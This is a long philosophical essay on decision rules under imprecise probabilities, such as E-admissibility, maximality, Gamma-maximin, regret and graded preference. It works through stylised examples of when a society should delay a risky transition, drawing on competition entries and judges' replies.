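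If a neighbouring delay is strictly better under every distribution, then the delay is not optimal under any of them. A delay passes this test if no neighbour is strictly better under every distribution, but passing shows that it is within a day of being optimal only if every value curve has a single peak. Thornley now uses a harder test, which an action passes if reflection could lead an agent to judge it the best, or joint best, of all available actions.

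In practice, no society could rank one day above the next. Thornley accepts that people who divide their options this finely will often choose a nowhere-optimal one, but he thinks this is forgivable because their powers of thought are limited.

### If nobody is offering the lottery

One commentator accepted that a lottery rules out the compromise when the lottery is available, as it already does under maximality, but denied that it does so when unavailable. Thornley replied with a case in which you have options A and B and remember once noticing a third option that beats B but not A. Even though you cannot remember what the third option was, it still seems wrong to choose B.

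The commentator answered that the case works only if the forgotten option is available now. That seems right, because a society whose institutions could not hold anyone to the result of a 74-year lottery never had that option. Without a binding lottery, the objection to the 4.6-year delay is that no weight makes it best, and Bradley and other defenders of maximality deny that this is a fault.

Thornley does not recommend tossing the coin either, because he uses lotteries only to rule options out. His society would therefore have to go at once or wait 74 years. Going at once lowers its chance in S from 36 to 20 percent, and waiting 74 years reduces its chance in H to almost nothing. Neither permitted delay beats the compromise in both worlds, although the lottery does.

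### After the coin has landed

Jesse Clifton, one of the competition's judges, objects to an agent preferring a lottery between A and B to C when it prefers neither A nor B to C. The agent knows in advance that it will lose this preference however the coin lands. The society in the two-world example would likewise have no preference for carrying out the result of its lottery.

Theorists of ambiguity also disagree about this point. *Ambiguous Contracts* (2023) describes Sophie Bade's condition that agents do not revise their beliefs after a signal independent of the matter at hand, such as a coin toss. *Randomization and ambiguity perception* (2025) instead makes the point Saito made in reply to Raiffa. The description of a lottery may also affect people's view of it. In the experiment in *Randomization advice and ambiguity aversion*, one video explained a coin-toss bet for each colour of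 ball, which corresponds to reading the table above by world, and another explained it for each result of the toss.

Thornley replies that anyone who denies the preference must give up Dissent, Unanimity or Justification. He also offers a case where such a preference looks reasonable. Suppose A benefits Amy, while B and C are the same act, which benefits Bobby. An impartial person may prefer a coin toss between A and B to C because the toss is fairer, even though they prefer neither A nor B to C. This shows that Clifton's principle has exceptions, but here the toss itself has value. The society's lottery is valuable only for its expected results, so the example gives less support to preferring that lottery.

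Thornley points out an even stranger consequence of his principles. Suppose that a badly run version of the 4.6-year plan gives a 30 percent chance in both worlds. A lottery with a two in three chance of that plan and a one in three chance of the earlier draw between the extremes is worth about 0.37. The society should therefore prefer this lottery to the well-run plan, even though it will probably end up with a plan that is worse in both worlds.

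Another suggestion was to enlarge the credal set until the agent's preferences before and after the toss agree. The added distributions would link the coin to the world, so that the toss tends to select waiting in H and going at once in S. The lottery would then no longer beat the compromise under every distribution. Thornley objects that no amount of reflection would lead anyone to believe in such a link. The reply was that the added distributions could represent how the agent chooses rather than what it believes. That would save the compromise, but the credal set would no longer contain only the opinions that the evidence leaves open.

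### Compromise for other reasons

The judges did not award a separate prize of up to $50,000 to any entry, because none had significantly changed their minds. Clifton's main reservation about Thornley's essay was that being uniquely best under one distribution is very weak support for an option. For example, staying at a relatively responsible AI company might be best under one distribution but terrible under another, where it would be better to leave and campaign for a pause. Clifton does not want such weak support to override other plausible moral views. He imagines an option that common-sense morality strongly favours but that is not best under any distribution. Its two rivals are morally unremarkable, and each is best under one distribution and terrible under the other. He thinks the first option should at least be permissible.

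Thornley agrees that a compromise delay can be permissible. On his view, it is impermissible as far as consequences are concerned, but it may be permissible once the agent accounts for its own moral uncertainty. He compares choosing such a delay to refusing to push someone in front of a trolley to save five people. A society could defend a compromise delay in this way if, for example, it needed a few years to obtain public consent.

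The more a compromise delay loses, the stronger the other reasons for choosing it must be. The 4.6-year delay loses at least 15 percentage points at every weight, so consent would have to be worth a great deal to justify it. In the version with a hazard of 0.06, the 12-year delay loses only one percentage point at its most favourable weight, and a society that gives that weight some credence could accept the loss for a fairly modest moral reason.

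## What it means that several delays are permitted

In the progress example, a society that knows α is between 0.05 and 0.3 may wait anything from 11.4 to 33 years, because each of those delays is best under some distribution in its credal set. Suppose an official must name the date, and her advisers tell her that delays of 12 and 30 years are both permitted. They could mean any of four things:

- **The delays are equally good.** She loses nothing by taking either.
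- **The delays are incomparable.** Neither is better, and they are not equally good.
- **Each delay is definitely permissible.** She does nothing wrong by naming 12 years, and nothing wrong by naming 30.
- **It is indeterminate whether each delay is permissible.** There is no fact of the matter about whether naming 12 years would be wrong, or about whether naming 30 would be.

Equality and incomparability are claims about how good the delays are. An adviser who thinks the delays are incomparable still has to say whether choosing one of them would be wrong.

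### Adding a small benefit

*Maximal cluelessness* (Mogensen 2019) defines an agent with a credal set as indifferent between two options if the options have the same expected value under every distribution in the set. The delays of 12 and 30 years do not meet this condition.

| Delay | Chance of coming through if α = 0.05 | If α = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 11.4 years | 86.7% | 97.1% |
| 12 years | 86.9% | 97.1% |
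| 30 years | 90.0% | 94.2% |
| 33 years | 90.0% | 93.6% |

The 30-year delay is better if α is below about 0.137, and the 12-year delay is better if α is above that.

Philosophers often test whether two options are equally good by slightly improving one of them. Williams's *Indeterminacy, Angst and Conflicting Values* gives the example of a donor who can pay by Visa or Mastercard. If Visa offers to add half a percent to the donation, the donor should use Visa. But someone torn between repaying a debt and sending the money to their home village in an emergency will still be torn if a card company adds half a percent to the money sent home.

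Suppose a backup system would be ready only for a transition in year 12, and would raise the chance of success by 0.1 percentage points at every rate of progress. Without the backup, an official who was certain that α is 0.137, and who could choose only between 12 and 30 years, would be indifferent, because both delays would give her a 93.9 percent chance of success. With it, she should choose 12 years. For an official who cannot rule out any rate from 0.05 to 0.3, both delays remain E-admissible even with the backup, because the 12-year delay is still about three points worse than the 30-year one if α is 0.05. Both also remain E-admissible if the 30-year delay gets the small benefit instead, so the two delays are not equally good.

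If the choice were only between the 12-year and 30-year delays, a benefit for the 12-year delay would have to exceed 3.1 points to rule out the 30-year one, and a benefit for the 30-year delay would have to exceed 2.9 points to rule out the 12-year one. But a benefit of 0.1 points for the 12-year delay is enough to make every other delay from 11.4 to about 14 years nowhere-optimal, because none of them is more than 0.1 points better than 12 years under any distribution that makes it best.

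The test shows that the official is not indifferent, but not why. A strict Bayesian of the kind Levi describes, who has a single probability but has not worked it out, might hesitate over the improved delay too. The delays are incomparable only if the agent really permits several distributions.

### Open to choice, with the conflict unresolved

Levi thinks that an agent may choose any E-admissible delay even though the conflict between the distributions remains. Choosing one does not commit the agent to judging it best under every distribution, or under a single correct one. The official can name 12 years without believing that progress will be fast. She only has to accept that 12 years is best under some distribution she has not ruled out.

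Advisers who disagree about the rate of progress can therefore act together before settling their dispute. Levi notes that a decision sometimes cannot wait for the consensus people may reach at the end of an inquiry. The advisers can agree that delays of 12 and 30 years are both permissible, and research can continue after the official names a date.

Under Levi's advice, the official must therefore name a date between 11.4 and 33 years away, but expected value permits any date in that range.

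### When nothing is definitely permissible

In *A Decision Theory for Imprecise Probabilities*, Rinard (2015) offers a rival reading based on supervaluationism, a theory of vague language. On this theory, a patch of colour is determinately red if it counts as red on every reasonable way of making the word "red" precise. If it counts as red on only some of them, it is indeterminate whether the patch is red. Rinard treats the distributions in a credal set the same way. An action is determinately permissible if it is permissible according to every distribution, and determinately impermissible if it is permissible according to none. If the distributions disagree, it is indeterminate whether the action is permissible.

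On Mogensen's account, it is false that the official prefers a 12-year delay to a 30-year one, and also false that she prefers the 30-year delay. Mogensen notes that a supervaluationist would say each claim is neither true nor false.

If the official could choose only between 12 and 30 years, and could rule out every rate below 0.137, then 12 years would be at least as good as 30 under every remaining distribution and so determinately permissible. If every delay is available and rates range from 0.05 to 0.3, no delay is best under every distribution. For each delay from 11.4 to 33 years, it is indeterminate whether that delay is permissible, and every other delay is determinately impermissible. Yet it is determinately true that some delay is permissible, because each distribution has a best one. Supervaluationists similarly hold that a strip shading from red to orange determinately has a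 last red point, although no particular point is determinately the last.

This is hard to use as advice. The official knows that she should not name 40 years, but she must still name something. Bales (2017), in *Indeterminate permissibility and choiceworthy options*, considers two answers:

- **Conservative**, which Bales finds implicit in Rinard's paper: there is no fact of the matter about whether an indeterminately permissible option is worth choosing.
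- **Liberal**, which Bales attributes to Williams: if any options are determinately permissible, the agent should choose one of them, and otherwise it may choose any option that is indeterminately permissible.

The conservative answer gives the official no guidance for choosing within the range, while the liberal answer lets her name any date from 11.4 to 33 years away, as Levi would also say.

Williams reaches the liberal answer over two papers. *Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy* (2014) starts from a rule that permits any option that is best on some way of resolving the indeterminacy. His later paper distinguishes strong and weak permission. An option is weakly permissible as long as it is not determinately wrong, even if it is indeterminate whether it is strongly permissible. Merely weak permission is a last resort, for cases in which no option is determinately permissible.

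Bales objects that some weakly permissible options are plainly bad choices. To adapt his example to delay, suppose the official can choose 12 years, 30 years, or 30 years under a treaty that does no harm if α is 0.05 but lowers the chance of success at every higher rate. If α is certainly 0.05, the two 30-year plans tie for best, so it is indeterminate whether the treaty plan is permissible. But she has no reason to choose it, because the plain 30-year delay is never worse and usually better. The treaty plan is also E-admissible, so the objection applies to Levi's rule too. Both views can avoid the objection by first discarding options like this one, as Troffaes does.

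Bales is less sure about an option that lies between two others on every ranking, such as the 4.6-year compromise in the two-world example. Rinard's theory makes this delay determinately impermissible because no distribution makes it best. Bales thinks hedging might still be reasonable if indeterminacy resembles ordinary uncertainty. He suggests adding up an option's values across the ways of resolving the indeterminacy, perhaps with weights. In the two-world example, this amounts to choosing a value for w, so it could never select the 4.6-year delay. In the progress example, it would require weights on the distributions, which the official has no basis for assigning.

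### What the disagreement depends on

Horton and Ross's proposal about uncertain values, in *Evaluative Uncertainty and Permissible Preference*, helps to locate the disagreement. On their view, a permissible option is one that maximizes expected utility relative to permissible preferences, and it is permissible in the same sense as those preferences. If the same is true of probabilities, the status of a 12-year delay depends on the status of the distributions that make it best. If the official is definitely allowed to use one of them, as Levi holds, she is definitely allowed to name 12 years. If it is indeterminate whether she may use any of them, it is also indeterminate whether she may name 12 years.

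Levi's reading suits a 12-year delay better. Once a distribution is in the credal set, the official has no further standard by which using it could be wrong. But indeterminacy fits naturally at the edges of the set, which are what Carr criticized as arbitrary. Suppose it is vague whether the slowest credible rate is 0.045 or 0.055, so that the longest permitted delay is either 34.4 or 31.6 years. Then even on Levi's reading, it is indeterminate whether a 33-year delay is permissible, though a 20-year delay definitely is.

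### Blame and regret

The readings also differ on how the official should judge her decision afterwards. Williams distinguishes regret over what was lost from angst, a lasting doubt about whether one did the right thing. Someone who can save only one of two cats from a burning house may grieve for the other and even feel responsible for its death, but has no reason to doubt that saving either cat was acceptable. If the two delays were equally good, the official could reassure herself in the same way.

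When it is indeterminate whether a choice was permissible, a neutral critic cannot condemn it, because that would mean taking a side on an unsettled question, but a peer who took the other side can. Suppose a second official has the same evidence and names a delay of 30 years. In Williams's account, each official must think that the other acted wrongly. Each also knows that the other reached the opposite answer by the same arbitrary procedure, and so has reason to distrust that procedure and keep reopening the question.

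This argument depends on Williams's view that people who act under indeterminacy commit themselves to a judgment. In his main example, Alpha enters a machine and Omega comes out, and the process leaves it indeterminate whether they are the same person. If Alpha accepts a holiday in exchange for hard labour that Omega will have to do, she commits herself to the view that she is Omega.

The rate of safety progress, α, is a different kind of unknown. *Indeterminate Oughts* (Williams 2017) contrasts a voter who cannot remember whether she promised to support a candidate with one who remembers every word she said, but whose words were a borderline case of promising. The official is like the forgetful voter with respect to α, because it has a value that she does not know. If naming 12 years led her to believe that progress is fast, she would be forming a belief about the world without evidence.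 Levi does not require her to form such a belief. On his reading, she and the second official have chosen differently without contradicting each other, and neither has grounds for calling the other's choice wrong.

Suppose she names 12 years and α later turns out to have been 0.05. She can reasonably regret the date, since waiting 30 years would have raised the chance of success by about three percentage points. On Levi's reading, she does not deserve blame, because 12 years was best under a distribution that her evidence allowed. On Rinard's, it was indeterminate whether she acted permissibly, and the discovery does not change that, because permissibility depends on the probabilities available at the time. On both readings, she would be at fault for naming 40 years, even if the transition went well, because a 33-year delay had a better chance of success at every rate she considered possible.

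### A permitted date can still be a costly mistake

The philosopher Ruth Chang questions whether borderline cases leave any lasting doubt. In her example, Jack must sort Herbert, who is borderline bald, into a "bald" or a "not bald" pile, and he need not worry about which. Williams replies that Jack can relax because nothing important depends on his choice. If the stakes were high, Jack would have reason to worry, even though Herbert would be just as borderline.

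The same distinction applies to delays. If progress is fast (α = 0.3), waiting 33 years instead of 11.4 raises the chance of catastrophe from 2.9 to 6.4 percent, because the extra 22 years of background hazard far outweigh the small remaining benefit of preparation. If progress is slow (α = 0.05), making the transition after 11.4 years instead of 33 raises the chance of catastrophe by about 3.3 percentage points, because the transition risk is still 11 percent at the earlier date. In the two-world example, only two delays are permitted, but choosing the wrong one lowers the survival probability by 71 percentage points in S and 90 in H.

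E-admissibility doesn't depend on how far a delay falls short of the best one, so a forbidden delay may also do little harm. In the progress example, a 34-year delay is nowhere optimal, but it is never more than 0.2 points worse than the permitted 33-year delay.

Two delays can both be permitted because they are equally good at every rate, or because each is much better than the other at some rates. Learning more about the rate before choosing is worthwhile only in the second case. If the rate α were equally likely to be 0.05 or 0.3, the best single delay would be about 20 years, with a 92.5 percent chance of success. Learning the true rate before choosing would raise that chance to 93.6 percent.

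## Rules for choosing within the permitted range

In the two-world example, E-admissibility permits both going at once and waiting 74 years, and expected value gives a society no further reason to prefer either. The society could simply pick one, but several theorists have proposed a second criterion that would select one date or at least rule some out.

### Security as a second criterion

Levi lets an agent apply a criterion of its own after discarding every option that is not E-admissible. His main example is security, which he takes to be an option's lowest expected value across the credal set. The agent chooses the E-admissible option with the highest security. In the two-world example, going at once gives at least a 20 percent chance of surviving in either world, while a 74-year wait gives almost none in H, so the society goes at once. Gamma-maximin also ranks options by their lowest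 expected value, but it compares all delays, so it selects a compromise delay of about 4.6 years, which Levi's first step removes.

Walley also allows security as a second criterion, but he applies maximality first. Maximality never removes the option with the best worst case, because any option that beat it under every distribution would have a better worst case. A society that applied maximality and then security would wait 4.6 years. In the progress example, all these procedures lead to going at once, because that option has the best worst case and is also E-admissible.

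Levi denies that security is "a counsel of pessimism". The agent applies it only after their beliefs have narrowed the options as far as they can. Attending to the worst distribution reflects the value the agent places on a guaranteed minimum, not a belief that this distribution is more likely. Other agents may adopt a different second criterion or none. Security can also mean the worst possible outcome instead of the lowest expected value. In that case, all the dates tie because catastrophe can follow any delay, so the criterion cannot help the agent choose between them.

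Even on the first reading, the selected date depends on where the credal set ends. If the society could rule out probabilities of H above 0.78, but none below, the 74-year wait would have a worst case of more than 20 percent and would become the more secure choice.

Bradley lists four consistency conditions that the two-step rule violates. The example of a five-year delay, whose worst case is 33 percent, shows how the rule violates two of them.

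| Available delays | Selected delay |
|---|---|
| 0 and 5 years | 5 years |
| 5 and 74 years | 5 years |
| 0, 5 and 74 years | 0 |

The five-year delay is E-admissible in each pair and has the better worst case, so the society chooses it. When all three delays are available, no probability function in the credal set makes the five-year delay optimal, so the society discards it and makes the transition at once. This switch violates contraction consistency, because the society changes its choice when it gains an option it does not take. Bradley compares this to a diner who chooses chicken, hears that the fish has run out, and orders steak instead. The switch also violates union consistency, which E-admissibility can violate even without the worst-case rule.

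The third condition is independence. Suppose only the delays of 0 and 74 years are available, and a fair coin determines whether the society's decision counts. If the coin lands tails, the transition happens at once regardless. Deciding to go at once still has a worst case of 20 percent, but deciding to wait has a worst case of 45 percent, because it amounts to an even chance of each date. The society would therefore decide to wait 74 years, although without the coin it would go at once.

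The last condition, non-domination, forbids choosing an option that is never better than some rival and sometimes worse. Such an option can be E-admissible, like the treaty plan in Bales's objection, and the security step does not always remove it. In Bradley's example, a £1 bet on ten heads in a row is E-admissible when nobody knows the coin's bias, and its worst case, zero, is the same as that of a £1 bet on a single head. The two-step rule therefore permits it. An agent can avoid this by discarding dominated options first, but the other three violations remain.

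Levi accepts that his procedure violates contraction consistency and other popular conditions. He thinks we should expect such violations when expected value does not rank the options. His reply explains why a society may choose differently from different menus, but the practical result is still odd. A society choosing among these three delays would wait five years if its institutions could not sustain a 74-year plan, and would transition at once if they could.

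### How much of the credal set supports each date

A society might prefer the date that is best under more of its credal set. Jansen, Schollmeyer and Augustin (2018), in *Quantifying Degrees of E-admissibility in Decision Making with Imprecise Probabilities*, picture the set as a committee of experts, each with one probability distribution. They define an option's maximal extent as the greatest distance between two experts who agree that it is best, where distance is the largest difference in the probability they give to any one state.

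In an example from Jansen and colleagues, the probability of the first of two states lies between 0.3 and 0.8. A bet on the first state is best when that probability is above 0.5, and a bet on the second is best when it is below. The extents of the two bets are therefore 0.3 and 0.2, which Jansen and colleagues suggest is a reason to prefer the first. In the two-world example, going at once is best for every probability of H from 0.441 to 1, so its extent is about 0.56, compared with 0.44 for the 74-year wait. By this rule, the society would go at once.

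An option can have a large maximal extent even if the region that supports it is long and thin. Jansen and colleagues therefore add a second measure, the uniform extent, which is the furthest that any one probability can move up or down from some central distribution, with the others adjusting evenly, while the option stays best. The uniform extent is 0.28 for going at once and 0.22 for waiting 74 years.

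A share of support can depend on how the agent describes the possibilities, as can the results of the principle of indifference. The official in the earlier example knows that α is between 0.05 and 0.3 and must choose between delays of 12 and 30 years. The 12-year delay is better over 65 percent of the range of rates. If she instead describes progress by the time the transition risk takes to halve, the 12-year delay is better over only 24 percent of the range of halving times.

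The two extents avoid this problem because they measure differences in probability rather than in rates, but they still depend on the list of states. Suppose the society divides S into two versions that differ only in something irrelevant to the transition, such as whether a distant star has planets, and has no view about which version is more likely.

| List of states | Measure | Going at once | Waiting 74 years |
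|---|---|---|---|
| H and S | Maximal extent | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| H and S | Uniform extent | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| H and two versions of S | Maximal extent | 0.56 | 1 |
| H and two versions of S | Uniform extent | 0.19 | 0.22 |

The 74-year wait is still best exactly when the probability of H is below 0.441. But two experts who are both certain that waiting is safe can now disagree completely about the star, which makes them as far apart as any two experts can be. Both measures now favour waiting 74 years, so listing an irrelevant fact would change the society's date by seven decades.

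How the support is divided also depends on which delays are available. The best long delay varies by only about ten hours with the probability of H, so if the society chooses among delays in whole months, one long delay has all the support from probabilities of H below 0.441. If it chooses among delays in whole minutes, about 600 long delays share that support, while going at once still has 56 percent of the total.

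Counting support also raises a more basic doubt, because an agent who has suspended judgment among distributions has not committed to trusting a wide region more than a narrow one. Treating 56 percent of the range as a 56 percent chance of being right would bring back the second layer of probabilities that Levi rejects.

Jansen and colleagues also propose a way to grade options that are not E-admissible. Maximality lets an option match or beat different rivals under different distributions, and their rule limits how far apart these distributions may be. The rule is equivalent to E-admissibility if the distributions may not differ at all, and to maximality if they may differ by any amount. In the two-world example, a five-year delay is at least as good as going at once if the probability of H is 0.235 or less, and at least as good as waiting 74 years if it is 0.618 or more. The gap between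 these probabilities is 0.38. For a ten-year delay it is 0.48, so the five-year delay is closer to being E-admissible. A society could use the gap to compare compromises, but it would still have to decide how large a gap to tolerate.

### Degrees of preference

Magnus Vinding wants to replace all-or-nothing verdicts with verdicts that come in degrees. He mainly objects to treating maximality as a complete account of which options an agent has reason to favour. He imagines a group of beings who will be tortured for life unless someone intervenes. Across the credal set, the expected effect of intervening ranges from adding a nanosecond of torture to preventing all of it. Under maximality, the agent has no more reason to intervene than to do nothing.

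Suppose that very weak evidence removes the nanosecond. Intervening is then better under every distribution, so the agent must intervene. Much stronger evidence would not have changed the verdict if it had left even slight disagreement among the distributions. Vinding finds it implausible that such weak evidence should matter so much. If the ends of the range are vague, the point at which the verdict changes is either arbitrary or also vague.

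He thinks the same problem affects ordinary choices. Perhaps some exotic possibility always prevents complete agreement, in which case maximality cannot recommend even sensible safety precautions. Or perhaps maximality recommends them when the agent considers only the near future. Then, as the agent looks further ahead and becomes more uncertain, at some point a slightly longer horizon must eliminate a definite preference.

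The delays that E-admissibility permits can change just as abruptly. If the probability of H lies between 0.44 and 1, the society may go at once or wait 74 years, but if the lower limit is 0.442 instead, it must go at once.

Vinding's illustrative rule uses the range of expected values that each option has across the credal set. Let M be the midpoint of this range and h half its width. If A is better than B under every distribution, the agent fully prefers A. Otherwise, the degree to which it prefers A is

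(M_A − M_B) / (h_A + h_B)

and a negative result favours B. Going at once has values from 0.2 to 0.9, with a midpoint of 0.55. The 74-year wait has values from almost 0 to 0.91, with a midpoint of about 0.46. The society therefore prefers going at once to a degree of only 0.12. If the probability of H cannot be below 0.44, the degree is 0.996, so the last step to full preference is tiny.

Vinding defends the midpoint as the estimate whose worst possible error is smallest, though he says that other graded rules may be better. He wants the degrees to guide how much an agent stakes on an option and how much effort it puts into learning more. A donor can do this by dividing money between projects, but a society has to make its transition on one date, so a degree of 0.12 can only mean going at once, perhaps after trying again to find out which world it is in.

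When there are only two worlds, the midpoint of a delay's range is its expected value at the middle weight, so in the two-world example Vinding's rule gives the same date as a precise probability of one half for H. In the progress example, the rule averages each delay's chance at the slowest and fastest rates, leaves out the rates between them, and selects a delay of 10.4 years. The society's degree of preference for this delay over going at once is 0.93, although going at once is the more secure option.

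One of the competition's judges objected that the rule violates independence, because adding the same background consequences to both options can reverse the preference. In Vinding's example, which uses four distributions, option Z is a background prospect that the agent faces whatever it chooses.

| Option | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Midpoint of range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
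| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 | −1 |
| Z | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A and Z | 0 | −2 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| B and Z | −1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |

The agent prefers A to B, but it prefers B with Z to A with Z. Vinding replies that this reversal can happen only when neither option is better under every distribution, and maximality doesn't rank the options in that case anyway. He also thinks an agent that judges options by the range of their total value may reasonably care about Z, because Z changes which distributions produce the highest and lowest totals.

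That is a lot to require of a rule for choosing a delay, because a society would have to work out the value of everything else that might happen, including matters its decision cannot affect, before it could compare two delays. The problem does not appear in the two-world example because reversals of this kind need more than two worlds.

DiGiovanni, who was also a judge, doubted that degrees remove the indeterminacy. If the ends of the range are very vague, an agent may be unable to tell whether an option's possible benefits extend further than its possible harms, and therefore which midpoint is higher. Vinding answers that the zone of indecision is at least much narrower than under maximality. The two-world example supports both views. Suppose the probability of H runs from 0 to some upper limit. Under E-admissibility, both dates are permitted whenever the limit is above 0.441. Under the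 midpoint rule, the preferred date changes at a limit of about 0.88, so a society is in doubt only if it is unsure which side of 0.88 its limit falls on. But a society that finds limits of 0.8 and 0.95 equally acceptable would still be in doubt.

Vinding's rule also has an abrupt step. If α is between 0.05 and 0.3, a 33-year delay is better than a 34-year delay at every rate, so the society fully prefers it. If the lower limit is 0.047, the 34-year delay is very slightly better at the slowest rate, and the degree of preference drops from 1 to about 0.02. Vinding acknowledges that a tiny change can have this effect. He mentions dropping the clause about full preference, which would remove the step, but an option that is better at every rate could then be preferred only to a tiny degree. The judge who raised the independence objection suggested treating betterness as vague. That would also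 remove sudden changes in the verdict, but the agent would still have to draw an arbitrary line when acting.

### A short list chosen by regret

Maximality and E-admissibility can each permit any number of options, from one to the whole menu. Nakharutai, Destercke and Troffaes (2024), in *Regret-based budgeted decision rules under severe uncertainty*, consider a decision-maker who has the time or money to examine only a few. The decision-maker sets a limit, k, and wants the list of at most k options that minimizes regret about the options left out. The regret of keeping option A instead of option B is the largest amount by which B's expected value exceeds A's under any distribution in the credal set.

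The two versions of the rule both involve an imagined opponent who may choose any option not on the list. In the first version, the decision-maker chooses an option from the list, and the opponent then picks the alternative that causes the most regret. In the second, the opponent picks first, and the decision-maker answers with the best option on the list. The table shows both versions applied to the two-world example with delays of 0, 5, 10, 20, 40 and 74 years.

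| Limit | Decision-maker chooses first | Opponent chooses first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 years | 5 years |
| 2 | 0 and 20 years | 0 and 40 years, or 0 and 74 years |

If the society may keep only one date, the five-year delay has the smallest maximum regret, at 57 percentage points, compared with 71 for going at once and 90 for waiting 74 years. When every delay is available, maximum regret is lowest at about 4.7 years. This is close to the Gamma-maximin date because the best achievable chances in H and S are almost equal, at 90 and 91 percent, so minimizing the largest shortfall from them is nearly the same as maximizing the lowest chance.

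If the limit rises to two, the five-year delay disappears from the list. Nakharutai and colleagues point out that this can happen, so a decision-maker cannot build a longer list by adding to a shorter one. When two lists tie, as in the bottom right of the table, they suggest choosing one at random.

They compare their rules only with maximality. They prove that, in the first version, the list always contains at least one maximal option, and that if the list is limited to one option, that option is maximal. This does not exclude nowhere-optimal delays, such as the five-year and 20-year delays. A society that wants to exclude them has to apply E-admissibility first. Of the two options that remain, going at once has the lower maximum regret.

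Choosing by regret also depends on the menu, but here in the opposite way from choosing by security. The five-year delay has more regret than going at once or waiting 74 years when it is paired with either one alone, but it has the least regret when all three options are available. Bradley finds the same pattern in a choice among three bets. He notes that minimizing regret satisfies non-domination but violates both contraction and union consistency.

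The regret rule is more attractive in the progress example with the full interval of rates. The delay with the smallest maximum regret is about 20 years, and at every rate its chance of success is within 1.3 percentage points of the best possible. Going at once, the choice under the security rule, could leave the chance of success 17 points below the best. The 20-year delay is also E-admissible. There is a good case for it if an official wants one date she can defend whatever the rate turns out to be.

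### More caution when more is at stake

The decision theorist Brian Hill makes the credal set depend on the importance of the decision. The agent has a series of nested credal sets and is more confident in a judgment if it holds throughout a larger set. More important decisions call for more confidence, so the agent uses a larger set for them. In Hill's best-known model, the agent compares options by their lowest expected utility across that set, but it could apply E-admissibility instead.

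Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin earlier proposed grading distributions by reliability and choosing by the worst case. Bradley notes that their rule is Gamma-maximin if all the distributions are equally reliable.

Suppose the society in the two-world example has three sets of this kind.

| Confidence required | Probability of H | E-admissible delays | Gamma-maximin delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.2 to 0.4 | 74 years | 74 years |
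| Medium | 0.1 to 0.5 | 0 and 74 years | 74 years |
| High | 0 to 1 | 0 and 74 years | 4.6 years |

For a minor decision, such as how to spend a small research grant, the society may assume that the probability of H is between 0.2 and 0.4, without claiming to have ruled out every value outside that range. This is a sensible account of how people can act on opinions they would not rely on if their lives were at stake.

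The society stakes its survival on the date of the transition. If the highest stakes require the largest set, Hill's approach returns the society to the set it started with and gives it no new reason to prefer one permitted date to another. The society could settle for medium confidence even for this decision, since the confidence it demands depends partly on how cautious it is. But under the worst-case rule, doing so would change the delay from 4.6 years to 74.

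The approach may help more with fine adjustments. If α is between 0.05 and 0.3, the chances of success after 20 and 21 years differ by less than 0.2 percentage points at every rate. Someone who measures the stakes by how much difference the choice makes could therefore use the largest set to find the permitted range and a smaller one to choose between neighbouring dates within it. This wouldn't work for someone who measures the stakes by the worst possible outcome, because catastrophe is possible on either date.

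A commentator on Vinding's essay objected that confidence-based theories assume, without justification, more structure than a credal set has. The commentator argued that an agent needs several distributions because it cannot say which of them is more plausible, so it has no basis for grading them. Vinding replied that anyone who can separate plausible distributions from implausible ones can probably make some finer distinctions too. That seems right for extreme weights, which many people would include in the set only reluctantly. It is much less clear that they could say whether 0.3 or 0.5 is the better supported probability for H, and the choice between going at once and waiting 74 years depends on that.

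### Values and arbitrary choices

The table gives the delay that each rule selects when the probability of H can be anything from 0 to 1 and when α can be anything from 0.005 to 0.3.

| Rule | Two-world example | Progress example |
|---|---|---|
| E-admissibility alone | 0 and 74 years | 0 to 39.8 years |
| Gamma-maximin | 4.6 years | 0 |
| E-admissibility, then security | 0 | 0 |
| Largest share of the credal set | 0, or 74 years if S is divided | depends on how the rates are described |
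| Highest midpoint | 0 | 10.4 years |
| Least regret | 4.7 years | about 20 years |
| E-admissibility, then least regret | 0 | about 20 years |
| Worst case in the set for the highest stakes | 4.6 years | 0 |

Four of the rules can select going at once in the two-world example, but their agreement supports that choice less than agreement among four independent rules would. With two worlds and no limits on the probability of H, the share of the set and the midpoint both favour going at once because the two dates tie at a weight below one half, so neither rule adds support to the other.

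Security and regret reflect different values. A society that chooses by security wants the best guaranteed chance of survival, while one that chooses by regret wants to avoid falling far short of what it could have achieved. In the progress example, these aims lead to dates about 20 years apart. People could agree on every probability and still disagree about which aim matters more, or about how much confidence a society should demand before it risks everything. Whether the society should first discard nowhere-optimal delays is a dispute about rational choice. Under the regret rule, the answer alone determines whether it goes at once or waits 4.7 years.

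Other differences come from choices that have no moral basis, such as dividing S in two or describing progress by a halving time instead of a yearly rate. The exact ends of the credal set are also often arbitrary, and they affect every rule in the table. Before relying on one of these rules, a society can repeat the calculation with another description of the worlds and slightly different ends for the credal set. If the selected date moves by decades, the society has found no good reason to choose it.

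## Picking a delay without a further reason, and picking again each year

A society that accepts none of these rules still has to set a date. The official who may name any delay from 11.4 to 33 years can pick one, which means choosing it without a reason to prefer it to the others. Stone (2014), in *Non-Reasoned Decision-Making*, lists picking, randomizing, deferring and judging as ways to decide when reasons do not single out an option, and thinks each may be appropriate in different conditions.

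The philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser distinguished picking from choosing in a 1977 paper. By their definition, quoted by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein in *Picking vs. Choosing*, an agent chooses when its preference between the options determines which one it takes. A shopper facing two identical tins has no such preference and can only pick. Ullmann-Margalit adds that picking need not be trivial, because its defining feature is that the reasons for each option are equally balanced.

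The official's reasons are not balanced in that sense, because a small bonus for the 12-year delay does not make it better than the 30-year one. The wrong pick can also lose her about three percentage points. Troffaes points out that when an agent knows what each option will bring, all its optimal options bring the same gain, so it needs to find only one. The official has no such assurance, so although she may pick without a further reason, how she picks can still matter.

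### Lots, defaults, guesses and votes

Drawing lots can be worse than choosing a date in the middle, even though two camps that disagree about α might both accept the draw as fair. This was true of the earlier coin toss between going at once and waiting 39.8 years. For the official, a 20-year delay is better than a coin toss between 12 and 30 years at every rate she considers possible. A lottery between the extremes beats the compromise only in the two-world example.

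Another method is to stay with the default. The economist Truman Bewley proposed that an agent with a set of distributions should leave the status quo only for something better under all of them, an assumption he called inertia. The status quo is clear enough for someone deciding whether to sell a house, but much less clear for a society deciding when to act, because its situation changes even if it does nothing.

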